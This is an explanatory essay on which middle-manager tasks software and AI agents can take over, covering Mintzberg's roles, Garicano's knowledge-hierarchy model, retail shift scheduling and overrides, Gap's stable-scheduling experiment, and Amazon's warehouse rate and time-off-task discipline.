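# Automating the work of middle managers: which tasks software can take over and why coordination and people problems are harder

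## What middle managers do and what makes a task quantifiable

A middle manager manages other people, reports to a higher manager, and passes information and decisions between them. Examples include the manager of one shop in a chain, a hospital ward manager, a regional head of sales and the lead of a software team. A chief executive is not a middle manager, because they have no manager above them, and neither is a specialist without staff, however senior. Some writers use the term only for people who manage other managers, and call the rank below them line managers or supervisors. The broader definition is more useful for thinking about automation, because people at both levels do largely the same tasks.

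Middle management developed alongside the large firm. In *The Visible Hand* (1977), the business historian Alfred Chandler argued that nineteenth-century middle managers took over much of the coordinating that Adam Smith had credited to the "invisible hand" of the market. Critics have long called middle managers slow and expensive, and computers gave these critics a new argument, that managers look dispensable if software can carry figures up and instructions down. Yet Letian Zhang found that middle management had expanded in recent decades, according to *New Publication* (2023), a notice from the OOW Section, a group of American sociologists. Zhang also found that the work had shifted from supervising people towards getting them to collaborate, especially in firms that focus on innovation.

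Software already does some of what managers do, such as directing, monitoring and evaluating workers, which researchers call algorithmic management. AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as email, calendars and payment cards, can now do some tasks that used to need a person at a desk. How far they can take over a manager's work depends heavily on the task.

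### Ten roles and nine tasks

The French industrialist Henri Fayol wrote in 1916 that managers plan, organise, coordinate and control, and textbooks repeated the four words for decades. Henry Mintzberg, a Canadian management scholar, thought readers learned almost nothing from them. His chapter *The Manager's Job* gives examples that don't fit clearly under any of the four. One manager hears by telephone that a factory has burned down and suggests that a foreign subsidiary might supply the customers for now. Another presents a gold watch to a retiring employee.

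For his doctoral thesis in the 1960s, Mintzberg observed five chief executives for a week, timing their activities with a stopwatch. They ran a consulting firm, a teaching hospital, a school system, a high-technology company and a consumer goods manufacturer. He used his notes and other people's studies to identify ten managerial roles, which he set out in *Managerial Work* (1971) and then in a book, *The Nature of Managerial Work* (1973).

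The management site Thinkers50 briefly describes each of Mintzberg's ten roles. In the three interpersonal roles, a manager represents the unit to outsiders (figurehead), motivates staff (leader) and maintains lateral contacts (liaison). In the three informational roles, a manager monitors what is going on, passes information to subordinates and speaks for the unit to outsiders. In the four decision-making roles, a manager starts changes (entrepreneur), handles disturbances, allocates resources and negotiates.

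Mintzberg's five chief executives are weak evidence about middle managers, who have bosses. Kurke and Aldrich repeated his study with four managers for a week each and reported in *Mintzberg was Right!* (1983) that it held up in all important respects, but they too studied top managers. The other studies Mintzberg drew on are better evidence, because their subjects included foremen, factory supervisors and field sales managers. His roles seem to apply at each level of management, though their importance and purpose differ. For example, according to a management textbook from the City University of New York, a top manager uses the liaison role to collect favours and information, while a supervisor uses it to keep routine work flowing.

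Roles such as leader are still too broad to automate, so the table breaks the job into nine tasks, each with an example and the nearest of Mintzberg's roles. The matches are rough, since a single task can draw on several roles.

| Task | Example | Nearest role |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | A café manager draws up next week's rota | Resource allocator |
| Monitoring | A warehouse supervisor checks at noon how many orders have left | Monitor |
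| Reporting | A regional head sends last week's sales to head office | Spokesman |
| Measuring performance | A call-centre manager rates each agent for the quarter | Monitor, leader |
| Assigning work | A team lead decides which engineer takes an urgent bug | Resource allocator |
| Hiring | A ward manager picks one of four nurses after interviews | Leader |
| Coaching | A sales manager listens to a recruit's calls and talks them over afterwards | Leader |
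| Settling conflicts | An office manager deals with two colleagues who have stopped speaking | Disturbance handler |
| Negotiating with other departments | A marketing manager asks the legal team to move a contract up its queue | Negotiator, liaison |

Passing decisions down has no row of its own because it is part of most of the other tasks. Jenn Christison, a consultant, described it to Quartz as translation: senior leaders issue an edict, the middle manager works out what it means for the team, and when the team objects, the manager restates its practical concerns in terms executives will listen to. She added that getting departments to work together is equally important but gets less attention.

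### Where the time goes

It is hard to establish how much of the week middle managers spend on each task. Burton and Confino (2023), in *McKinsey finds middle managers are spending little time actually managing*, reported a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which middle managers put 31% of their time into their own work that involved managing nobody, 28% into managing people, 23% into strategy and 18% into administration. These figures are rough, because they rest on respondents' own estimates and McKinsey's categories, but the broad picture is plausible. If it is right, even software that took over every administrative task would free only about a day a week.

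Time diaries are a more careful method than estimates. For *How does working from home during COVID-19 affect what managers do?* (2021), Teodorovicz, Sadun and colleagues surveyed 509 American managers in August 2019 and a different group of 464 in August 2020. They counted anyone who supervised at least one other worker as a manager. Each respondent picked the most typical working day of the previous week and recorded what they did, choosing from 22 activities and giving start and end times. The average diary had 14.6 entries, some of them personal.

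Most of these managers moved from working in the office to working at home between the two summers. Their commuting fell by 27 minutes a day and their working time rose by 18 minutes. The time between their first and last work activities of the day grew by an hour. They did about one and a half more activities a day, and the average activity became 11 minutes shorter. Managers in large firms accounted for most of the change, and their time in meetings and calls rose by 34 minutes more than that of managers in smaller firms. Teodorovicz and colleagues suggest that managers were scheduling conversations to replace the chance ones they used to have in the office.

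The researchers cannot separate the effect of working from home from that of the pandemic, and the two waves covered different people. Still, if their interpretation is right, much of a manager's coordination used to happen in corridors, where it left no record, and working from home turned part of it into calendar entries. Those entries record times and names, but the researchers acknowledge that their data don't show what people said, or whether an exchange added anything or only made up for a poor communication channel.

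A more recent figure is much larger but rests on weaker evidence. The Helsinki software company In Parallel surveyed 247 managers in five countries and found that they spent 16.5 hours a week on status meetings, hunting for information and explaining the same work twice, as Bacudo (2026) reported in *AI users spend more time on coordination, study finds*. In Parallel sells software to managers, so it has an interest in a high figure. The survey also found that managers who used AI every day spent more time on coordination than the others did. This could mean that AI creates coordination work, or only that managers with the most of it start using AI first.

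### A test for quantifiable tasks

Some of these tasks are far easier to specify for a machine than others. A task is quantifiable when its inputs are recorded, its goal can be written down in advance, and its result can be scored.

Records matter because software can use only the information it receives. Records used to be limited to data already in columns, such as till receipts and badge swipes. Language models can also process ordinary prose, so email threads and meeting transcripts now count too.

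A written goal has to be precise enough that two readers would agree on whether someone had met it. "Cover every shift, with nobody above 40 hours" meets this standard, while "Get the best out of the new recruit" is a reasonable aim but too vague for a machine to work toward.

A score is useful if it arrives soon after the task and reflects how well the task was done. If an employee improves a year after her manager began coaching her, the cause may be the coaching, a year of practice, or help from a colleague. A score may also cover only the visible part of a job, and rewards tied to it can then draw effort away from the rest, which economists call the multitask problem.

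A language model can write a kind and sensible message to a struggling employee in a few seconds, but it is hard to find out whether the message was right for that employee. Without knowing that, nobody can compare the model with the manager or correct its mistakes, so the task is hard to quantify even though AI can produce the message. A task can become quantifiable if firms record more about it. Firms can also make a task look quantifiable by narrowing its goal, as when "settle the dispute" becomes "close the complaint within five days".

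A separate question from these three is whether it matters to the people affected who does the task. Giving a retiring employee a gold watch is quantifiable because the personnel system holds the retirement date, the goal fits in a sentence, and anyone can check whether the watch arrived. A courier could deliver it, but the occasion is valuable because someone who knew the employee's work hands over the watch. Who performs a task can therefore matter even when the task is quantifiable, and it may not matter for some tasks that are hard to quantify.

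The figures in a weekly sales report pass every test. The tills or the order system record every sale. The manager needs to state the goal only once: totals by region, set against target, in head office's inbox by nine on Monday. The totals can be checked against the accounts, and head office is unlikely to care who added them up. But if northern sales fell by a tenth and a director asks why, the answer may be that the biggest customer's buyer is on leave and will order next month. The regional head knows this but no system records it, so the explanation fails a test that the figures passed.

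A quarrel between two team members is hard to quantify. Suppose one analyst accuses another of taking credit for her work. A few messages exist, but most of the history consists of tone, glances and things that happened in a meeting last spring. The manager could write "they work together again" as the goal, but that would settle very little. Moving one of them to another team might be a good outcome or a cowardly one, and the manager may learn which only by talking to both. The result is also hard to score, because silence a month later may mean that they have made peace or that one of them has given up and is applying for jobs elsewhere.

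Whether a manager or a system handles the quarrel plausibly matters a great deal, but it isn't obvious whose ruling an employee would accept more readily. She may accept an unwelcome ruling from a manager who has listened and will have to live with the result. Or she may suspect that the manager has a favourite, and prefer a system with no personal ties to either party. Settling the question requires evidence about how people respond.

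Scholars have tried sorting whole roles in a similar way. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Managerial Work*, Lippert (2024) used Mintzberg's roles to review 53 studies. Lippert concluded that AI would probably replace some roles, that managers and AI would share others, and that the rest would stay with people and become more important. The review also found new work that appears once a firm uses AI to manage its staff. Sorting by role is reasonable but limited, because one role can include tasks that get very different results on the test. The monitor role, for example, includes both counting parcels and noticing that somebody looks exhausted.

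### Why firms have managers

In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano gave an influential explanation of why firms employ managers. He argued that knowledge is hard to acquire, but a person who has it can use it over and over. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) sets out this argument in a simple form.

In the model, work consists of solving problems. Each worker meets one problem per unit of time, say one a week, and produces something only if she can solve it. Problems are ordered from the most common to the rarest, and z is how far along this line a worker has learned. F(z) is the share of problems she can solve, and 1 − F(z) is the share she cannot. Learning costs c per unit of z, so a worker on her own would choose z to maximize F(z) − cz. She stops where the next problem is too rare to justify the effort of learning it.

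A firm can do better by letting people ask each other questions. Garicano shows that the best arrangement has workers learn the common problems while a smaller group, who produce nothing themselves, learn the rare ones and answer questions. He proves this by considering a manager who knows a common problem and a worker who knows a rare one, both equally hard to learn. If they swapped knowledge, the firm would gain because it would solve the same problems with the same amount of learning, but workers would refer fewer questions to managers. Economists call this arrangement management by exception.

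The pyramid also assumes that a worker who cannot solve a problem does not know who can. She asks the next level up, and the question keeps moving up until someone answers it. If she could easily find the right expert, she would go straight to that person, and much of the reason for a chain of command would disappear. An AI tool that directs questions to the right colleague would therefore weaken the hierarchy in a different way from one that answers them.

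The number of people who report directly to one manager, the span of control, follows from the manager's limited time. Each request costs the manager a fraction h of a week, whether or not the manager turns out to know the answer. With n workers, n(1 − F(z)) requests arrive each week and take up h·n(1 − F(z)) of it. That cannot exceed one week, so the largest possible span is

n = 1 / [h(1 − F(z))].

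Suppose each worker has one problem a week, workers pass a quarter of their problems up to a manager, and each request takes the manager half a week. The manager's span, the number of workers one manager can handle, is 1/(0.5 × 0.25) = 8, because eight workers send up two requests a week and those fill the manager's time. If an AI assistant answers half of those requests, the share passed up falls to 0.125 and the span doubles to 16. On this arithmetic, the firm needs half as many managers.

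But an assistant is likely to handle the easy questions and leave the hard ones to the manager. If each of those takes a full week, h rises to 1 and the span drops back to 8.

The span alone does not show how much the manager contributes. The last two columns of the next table compare the problems solved per person, including the manager, with the number each would solve if everyone worked alone with the workers' knowledge. These figures leave out the cost of learning and assume that the manager can answer every question.

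| Situation | Share passed up | h | Span | Solved per head, with manager | Solved per head, all alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.25 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| AI answers half the questions | 0.125 | 0.5 | 16 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Only hard questions remain | 0.125 | 1 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The manager has eight reports in both the top and bottom rows, but the manager's answers add 0.14 problems per head in the top row and about 0.01 in the bottom row. So a firm could keep the same number of managers after adopting AI and still gain much less from their answers. The bottom row is at the limit of the theory, because Garicano assumes that h is below 1, meaning that helping takes less time than doing. He also uses a single h for every problem, so letting it rise for the hard ones goes beyond his model.

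There is some evidence for the basic mechanism in work on American law firms, cited by Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, in which more knowledgeable managers led larger teams. Whether computers have reduced the number of managers overall is a separate question. On that, *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* (2026), published in *Management Science*, makes a prediction that depends on a similar pair of quantities: how much managers can supervise and how much supervision their staff need.

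Garicano's model is deliberately narrow. It assumes that workers always recognise a problem they cannot solve. Real workers with an AI assistant may accept a confident wrong answer, in which case they send fewer questions to managers without solving more problems. A firm that tracked only the number of questions would mistake this for success. The model also assumes that the same problem never comes up twice, so workers cannot reuse what they learn from an answer. That rules out coaching, which aims to help workers manage alone next time. The model explains the part of management that consists of knowing things, but leaves out motivation, conflict such as departments competing for budgets, and most of what Mintzberg meant by leading.

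### Tacit knowledge and local information

Even that part raises a difficulty for machines, because managers cannot hand over some of what they know. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg remark that finding the person with the answer is hard when knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but cannot fully put it into words or rules. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." His best-known example is recognizing a face. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd but could not write instructions that would let a stranger do the same. Similarly, an experienced manager may sense that a team has taken on too much well before it misses a deadline.

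For a long time this looked like a firm barrier to automation, because programmers had to write rules and there were no rules to write. Machine learning weakened that barrier. Software can now recognise faces because engineers trained it on many labelled examples, without anyone having to explain the skill. The same method could work for a manager's judgment wherever firms have kept many examples and can say which ones turned out well.

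Local information consists of facts that people on the spot know but that are not recorded in any system. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, called it "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", and gave examples such as a machine standing half idle, a colleague's underused skill, or surplus stock that would tide a firm over an interruption in supplies. Unlike tacit knowledge, such facts are easy to put into words. Hayek argued that statistics lump unlike things together and so lose details a decision may depend on, and he concluded that the person on the spot should decide.

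Hayek argued against central planning of a whole economy and in favor of the price system, in which buyers of tin use less of it when its price rises, without needing to know why it rose. Colleagues in the same firm seldom charge each other prices. Hayek also recognized that people making local decisions need outside information to fit those decisions into the wider economy. Inside a firm, middle managers provide much of this information by passing facts up to senior managers and context down to their teams.

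The obvious way to get local information into software is to record more of what happens at work, and a system that reads every message doesn't have to average away the details as Hayek's statisticians did. But some information will stay out of the software even when it is easy to put into words. For example, an employee who wants Fridays off because her father is ill may tell her manager why but not want the reason stored in a database.

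## Shift scheduling in shops, and managers who override the software

Drawing up a shop's rota is the part of a manager's week that comes closest to a textbook exercise. *Retail Labor Scheduling* (2004), an article from INFORMS, an association of operations researchers, called it a classic problem in operations research. The scheduler has to match staff to expected sales and customer traffic, satisfy many constraints and stay within the budget. An employee who wants Fridays off adds one more constraint, whatever her reason. The task also seems to pass the test for quantifiable tasks, because tills record the sales, the goal can be stated in one sentence, and payroll shows the cost within days.

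### From forecast to rota

Scheduling software forecasts demand for each part of the day, calculates how many staff are needed, finds the cheapest set of shifts that provides them, and assigns an employee to each shift.

Converting a forecast into staff numbers can be simple arithmetic. If the forecast is 60 customers in an hour and a cashier can serve 20, the shop needs three cashiers. Most retailers use a cruder rule and set each store's labour in proportion to its forecast revenue, according to *Setting Retail Staffing Levels*. The study found that the effect of staffing on revenue varied greatly between stores, so the researchers set staffing store by store, first in a field test and then across a whole chain for six months. Stores with high potential demand were among those that could use relatively more staff. Potential demand is hard to measure because sales records don't include customers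 who see a long queue and leave.

Choosing the shifts is a problem in optimisation. Suppose a shop divides its day into three periods that need 2, 4 and 3 staff. An early shift covers periods 1 and 2, and a late shift covers periods 2 and 3. If E is the number of early shifts and L the number of late ones, the software has to make E + L as small as possible while keeping

E ≥ 2, E + L ≥ 4, L ≥ 3.

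The answer is two early shifts and three late ones, so the shop needs five workers.

| Period | Staff needed | On early shift | On late shift | Staff present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

No rota can cover every period with four people. Nobody works in both period 1 and period 3, so the two people needed in period 1 and the three needed in period 3 must be five different people. This leaves one spare person in period 2.

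A real shop has dozens of periods, many possible shifts and different wages, but the problem still has one inequality for each period and a total cost to minimise. Labour rules, such as a cap on weekly hours, add more inequalities. Some American cities also regulate how far ahead employers must announce schedules. The Los Angeles ordinance, which Kwon and Raman examine in *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules*, protects almost anyone who works at least two hours a week in the city for a large retailer.

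Software that minimises paid time can do so by using shorter shifts. Under the rota above, the shop pays for ten periods of work but needs only nine. If one-period shifts are also allowed, it can schedule two early shifts, two late shifts and one person for period 3 alone. That meets the need exactly and cuts paid time by a tenth. But one person now travels to work for half the usual shift, and the calculation doesn't include that burden.

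A rota can fail at the last step, adding names. If three of the five employees can work only early shifts, at most two people are available for period 3 and no arrangement covers it. The software can report this or leave the gap, while a manager can phone employees to ask whether anyone will cover it.

### When managers change the rota

Shop managers often override scheduling software, meaning they change the schedule it recommends. Ananth Raman of Harvard Business School has said that store managers do this 66% of the time, according to *Managing Labor in Retail Stores and Supply Chain*, the analytics company C5i's account of a talk. At that rate, the software's schedule is usually a first draft that the manager revises. The rate alone doesn't show whether the managers' changes make the schedules better or worse.

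Raman, Caleb Kwon and Jorge Tamayo studied whether head office should let managers override the software at all. According to Harvard Business School's summary, their working paper, *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions* (2024), uses five years of administrative data from a large grocery retailer with more than 500 stores, where an AI tool forecast demand and scheduled labour. *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (Kwon, 2024) includes the work as a chapter on how managers can increase a store's labour productivity through overrides. That counts against locking the software, but it does not show that the typical override helps. Records of ordinary trading are hard to interpret because managers probably intervene most when something unusual is happening, such as a street festival. Any analysis has to separate the effect of the override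 from the effect of the event that prompted it.

Research on a related decision, which products to stock, gives a better idea of when overrides help. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a retailer whose managers could overrule a model's recommendations. In 38% of their overrides, they probably should have left the model alone. Their judgment was useful for new products and volatile demand, where past sales are a poor guide.

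Pressure from other people made the overrides worse. When managers overrode the model, they went below its recommendation only 7% of the time for company-owned stores, but 37% of the time for independent stores, in line with the owners' preferences. For the independent stores, they often turned down products that would probably have sold. Managers face similar pressure over rotas, since a popular employee may want every Saturday off. By analogy, a manager's changes are most likely to help in a newly opened shop or during roadworks, and least likely to help on an ordinary day.

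Managers may also correct software for the wrong reasons. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) analysed about 575,000 observations and found that people made larger adjustments after a poor forecast from AI than after one from a traditional model, even though the two performed identically.

Judging an override by whether it brought the forecast closer to actual sales can be misleading. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, which reports a large field experiment, found that better forecasts do not necessarily bring better profits. In shop staffing, for example, suppose each cashier can serve 20 customers an hour. A forecast of 5 customers when 15 arrive is far off but does no harm, because one cashier is enough either way. A forecast of 19 when 22 arrive is much closer but leaves the shop a cashier short.

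Managers at Amazon warehouses ignored the recommendations of staffing software, and some asked their superiors to switch off its controls, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, which draws on reporting by Business Insider. The managers complained that the software pulled workers out of areas that urgently needed them and didn't consider their individual strengths and weaknesses. Amazon's spokespeople replied that the reporting reflected the experiences of only a few managers. The company reportedly plans stricter controls to reduce manual overrides.

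Amazon will gain from having fewer overrides if most of them resemble the 38% in the stocking study, but it will lose information if they reflect facts that the software lacks. A firm could find out which is true by requiring managers to give a reason for each override and comparing the results by reason. After a few years it would also have enough labelled examples to train software on its managers' judgment.

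### Stable shifts at Gap

An experiment at the clothing retailer Gap suggests that the goal assumed so far, covering the need for staff at the lowest cost, is wrong or at least incomplete.

*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes a study of 28 Gap stores in San Francisco and Chicago that employed more than 1,500 people. Starting in 2015, managers in 19 of the stores adopted a new way of scheduling for nine months, while the other nine stores carried on as before. Under the new system, shifts had fixed start and end times, and employees worked the same shifts each week. Managers built a core team of part-timers who could count on at least 20 hours a week. They also received a little extra labour budget for times when the store seemed understaffed, and the stores used technology to make changing shifts easier.

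Early results from a study of stable scheduling showed a 7% rise in median sales and a 5% rise in labour productivity (Bauld, 2018, *Stable scheduling increases sales and employee productivity, study finds*). A later analysis in *Management Science* found a smaller 3.3% rise in sales and a 1.8% saving in labour, for a 5.1% gain in productivity. *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity*, from the think tank Equitable Growth, summarises that analysis and also gives a figure of 16.4% once the researchers allowed for how far stores actually followed the new practices. The 5.1% figure is safer because it measures the effect of asking stores to change, which is what a head office can do, and needs no assumptions about stores that only partly complied.

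Equitable Growth explains that stores saved labour, even though some had extra budget, because employees worked harder and arrived late less often. The team later reported evidence of benefits to workers' health as well. Kwon's thesis on a different retailer supports the finding about lateness, showing that inconsistent schedules can make employees more likely to arrive late or miss a shift. This matters to shops because about 10% of workers miss their shifts, according to C5i's account of Raman's talk.

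The experiment covered one retailer and a small number of stores. Because the stores changed five things together, it cannot show which changes caused the results. It also did not compare managers with software, since managers ran the schedules in both groups. It does show that a rota affects the people working it, and that minimising paid hours does not account for those effects.

Scheduling software could account for stability if a firm added a penalty for every shift that differs from the same employee's shift the week before. The optimiser would then weigh stability against labour costs. *The Impact of Schedule Consistency on Shift Worker Productivity* (2024) notes that employers who ignore consistency have more freedom to follow demand. Choosing the size of the penalty is difficult. Gap learned roughly what stability was worth to it only by running a nine-month experiment, and the answer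 may be quite different for a supermarket or a hospital.

Head office caused some of the schedule disruption at Gap through late changes to shipments, unexpected sales and visits from senior leaders. Equitable Growth's *How corporate headquarters could support store managers in providing predictable work schedules* describes a manager who had four days' notice of such a visit and had to add 100 to 150 hours of work to get the store ready. Somebody at head office knew about the visit before the store did, so a shared calendar would have fixed this. The problem can be explained without assuming that managers have special knowledge.

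### Whose child is ill

A good manager learns facts in the shop such as whose child is ill and which two employees cannot work together. According to the argument from local information, software that lacks these facts will produce a worse rota than the manager would.

Much of the information that managers use to adjust a rota is easy to record. An employee whose child has a fever can report at six in the morning that she cannot come in, and the scheduling software needs only the fact of her absence. It can then recalculate the rota at once, probably faster than a manager could at that hour.

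The recalculation may have no good answer, however. Suppose she was one of the three people on the late shift in the example. Period 3 is now one person short, and moving somebody from the early shift would leave period 1 short instead. The best solution is for an early worker to stay on, or for someone to come in on a day off, which means asking a favour. *Rapport in Organizations*, a study of a large fast-food chain in Colombia, examined how well managers adjusted staffing as a delivery platform spread across the country and brought in more orders. It describes workers' cooperation as critical to fitting shifts to demand. An employee may say yes because the manager covered for her last month. Software can send the same request to everyone on the list, and may even get an answer sooner, but it can offer less in return unless the firm lets it pay a bonus.

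Reasons also matter when requests conflict. If two people want the same Saturday off, one for a funeral and the other for a football match, a "first come, first served" rule can give the day to the football fan. A system that weighed reasons would do better, but employees would soon learn which ones worked, and anyone who kept a reason private would lose out. Managers hear false excuses too, and knowing their staff helps them judge requests, but they also have favourites.

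The two employees who cannot work together are a harder case. A programmer would write a rule that they never share a period. But any two shifts in the example overlap in period 2, when all five workers are present, so the rule would keep the two from ever working on the same day, and the shop would need a sixth employee. A manager has options that the rule excludes, such as putting one of them on the till and the other in the stockroom, or talking to them both. Many managers would also prefer not to enter such a rule, because it would leave a written record of the quarrel that the two employees might read.

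The argument from local information is weaker than it looks for facts about a rota, since most are short and people will report them if reporting is easy. It is stronger for what the manager does with those facts, which is often to persuade somebody or settle something.

### Working under the system

When software takes over the rota, employees also lose a person to argue with. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management about AI systems they used at work. In hospitals, AI advised clinicians, who made the final decision. In banks, it approved or refused loans, and staff explained the result to customers. In the five management cases, which included those of two crew members at chains and a supply chain analyst, it directed the work or made recommendations that people were expected to follow.

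One crew member called the scheduling system "like a new manager" and said that someone now came in weekly to check that staff were following it. The other said that staff complied for a while after each check and then went back to their own arrangements. The supply chain analyst complained that people who ignored the system's output broke everything for everyone else. Lee and colleagues argue that both views make sense, because managers see how tasks depend on each other while employees see mostly their own assignments.

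One crew member also complained that, of three people who started at 4:30 and finished at noon, the same one was always at the bar. The crew member guessed that the system favoured whoever was faster, but had no way to check. An explanation of one day's assignment would not have helped, because the pattern appeared only over many days. The same employee missed contact with managers and colleagues, which had become much rarer. Lee and colleagues conclude that the system had displaced the conversations in which staff used to ask questions, negotiate exceptions and learn how the place worked. Staff had also used those conversations to get bad rotas corrected.

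This evidence is only suggestive. Only three of the 16 people interviewed used automated scheduling systems, and each of the AI's roles appeared mainly in one industry, so the researchers cannot separate the effect of the role from that of the industry. The interviews came from sessions already used for a 2024 paper, so the systems predate the current generation of AI agents. The weekly check by a visitor also suggests that the employer had changed more than just its software. A shop that automated its rota but kept its manager on the floor might lose far fewer of these conversations.

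In a field experiment in a Chinese warehouse, workers were more productive and thought tasks were assigned more fairly when an algorithm, rather than a person, appeared to assign them, UCLA Anderson Review reports. But *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes five preregistered studies in which people felt lower in status under an algorithmic manager, partly because its use implied that their work was simple. Employees may welcome an impartial system for sharing out identical tasks, especially if they suspect their manager of having favourites, but resent it when they think their individual circumstances should be considered.

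AI agents that can read and write messages might provide part of that hearing. An employee could tell one that she is always on the late shift, ask why, and propose a swap, and the agent could search a year of rotas for the pattern. Hu and colleagues (2026), cited by Lee and colleagues, found that workers accepted AI agents standing in for managers as a supplement to talking with the manager but rejected them as a substitute. Supervisors may be no happier. Özdemir and colleagues (2026), also cited by Lee and colleagues, found that supervisors were blamed for algorithmic decisions they could neither fully understand nor contest. Agents also still make mistakes that older scheduling software is designed to rule out. Luna, the AI agent in charge of a shop called Andon Market, failed to schedule an employee for opening day, according to SUCCESS. A firm would do better to have the agent collect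 requests and explain results while an ordinary optimiser checks that every period has enough staff.

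## Monitoring and performance measurement in warehouses

Once a shift starts, a manager has to track the work and judge how well each person does it. Software can do more of this in a warehouse than in most workplaces, because workers scan a barcode almost every time they handle an item. The scans record how many items each worker handled, and when. Amazon's warehouses are the best documented, because lawsuits, regulators and a Senate inquiry have made public internal records that firms usually keep private.

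### From scan to warning

Amazon's software counts the units a worker scans or packs per hour, so someone who packs 320 boxes in four hours has a rate of 80. The company compares each worker with others who do the same job at the same site. Stephens (2020), a human resources director at Amazon, described the procedure under oath in *Declaration of Alexsis Stephens*, in a lawsuit that warehouse workers brought in New York.

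Amazon sets the target at the rate that 75% of workers reached or beat over the previous five weeks. Suppose 20 people pack boxes at one site, and their rates run from 62 to 100 boxes an hour in steps of two. The fifteen fastest pack 72 or more, so the target is 72. Amazon resets the target at least once a quarter, and sometimes weekly in busy periods.

A target set at the rate that three-quarters of the team reaches can rise even if nobody speeds up. If the five people below a target of 72 an hour leave and five newcomers pack 80 an hour, the target rises to 80. The four people who pack 72, 74, 76 and 78 met the old target but miss the new one, though they work as fast as before.

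Next, the computer drafts a warning for each worker in the slowest 5% who meets certain other criteria. Workers do not see these drafts. Managers review them every week and, according to Stephens, often exempt many of the workers. Before issuing a warning, a manager must hold what Amazon calls a "seek to understand" conversation, in which the worker can explain the low rate.

Whether a worker gets a warning also depends on the rule's other criteria. The US Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), based on an eighteen-month investigation of Amazon by its majority staff under Bernie Sanders, the chair, gives some of them. Amazon told the committee that the rule covers only entry-level staff who have at least 160 hours' experience and have spent at least five hours on the job that week. In 2020 the system also picked out only people working at half the expected rate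 or less. Under that condition nobody in the example would get a warning, because the slowest packer manages 62 against a target of 72. The committee could not establish whether the condition still applies. Without it, people in the slowest 5% could get warnings however well the team works.

According to leaked Amazon documents that PressProgress described in *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon’s Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers to Scan*, a worker's third warning was the final one, and after that the case could "progress to termination".

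In 2020, whenever more than five minutes passed without a scan, the software added the gap to the worker's "time off task" for the day. It automatically excluded lunch and paid breaks, and a manager could remove other gaps, such as time spent on a fault at the workstation. Stephens swore that a worker could be disciplined only if their total exceeded 30 minutes in a shift and was the highest among workers on the same job.

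Amazon's *Accumulated TOT Guidelines* (2023) match each total of time off task (TOT) to a penalty. The campaign group Foxglove published the guidelines, which are instructions for managers at a New York warehouse.

| Minutes off task in a day | No warning in past 12 months | Already on a first warning | Already on a final warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–59 | First written warning | Final warning | Dismissal |
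| 60–119 | Final warning | Final warning | Dismissal |
| 120 or more | Dismissal | Dismissal | Dismissal |

A short program could apply this table, but the guidelines require people to review the total before a penalty is given. The manager asks the worker for reasons and subtracts time lost to genuine obstacles. HR staff must approve every warning. Before a final warning or a dismissal, they also join an interview in an office, where the worker writes a statement. Regular staff with 90 days' service can appeal to the site leader or to a panel made up mostly of fellow workers.

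Software therefore counts, compares, ranks and drafts, while people hear excuses and decide on penalties. Amazon's side has given conflicting accounts of this division. In a letter quoted by Digital Trends, a lawyer for the company told the National Labor Relations Board that the system "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" without supervisors' input. The letter became public with documents showing that Amazon had dismissed hundreds of people at one site in about a year for missing productivity thresholds. Amazon replied that the lawyer was wrong, according to KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*. Stephens's account is more detailed and was given under oath, so it is the better guide to the policy, though it is less reliable on what managers did on the floor.

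### How managers use their discretion

One case in the Senate committee's files shows that a manager can hear a worker's explanation and still discipline them for idle time recorded by software. In December 2023 a worker had 48 minutes of unexplained idle time in a day and told the manager about several trips to the toilet. The manager exempted 14 minutes for the walk there and back in a million-square-foot warehouse, and issued a written warning for the other 34. Stephens had sworn in 2020 that managers knew not to discipline anyone for time in the bathroom.

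Managers also have to meet numerical targets. At several sites, junior managers had to audit the slowest workers every shift, and a program prompted them to ask for the worker's current rate. In one audit, the manager checked whether a worker took less than a second to read the screen. A junior manager told the committee that her superiors would blame weak results on audits she had not done. She disliked pressing people to work harder when they might be having a bad day.

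In March 2020 Amazon suspended warnings for low speed because of the pandemic. Its own analysts noticed that managers then wrote more warnings for behaviour, attendance and safety. Managers who had grown used to disciplining people may have found other grounds. The pandemic may also have caused more absences and breaches of safety rules, so the figures do not show how much of the discipline came from the managers and how much from the software.

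### Amazon's reply and the law in 2026

The Senate committee concluded that Amazon's pace of work injures people. It relied largely on workers who chose to come forward, including 135 whom its staff interviewed, and received only 285 documents from Amazon. Amazon answered that 135 people are a tiny part of its front-line workforce of more than 800,000 in the United States. It said its rate of recordable injuries fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023 while deliveries got faster, and that a Washington state judge had found no proof that its pace of work was hazardous. It also argued that its targets are only what the vast majority of a team already achieves, adjusted for the season.

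That is a fair description of a target at the 25th percentile, and such a target is not impossible to meet. But it could still rise as slower people leave. Workers may also be unable to check it. Fairwork (2025), a research project on working conditions, described a British warehouse worker who did not really know how Amazon calculated her rate.

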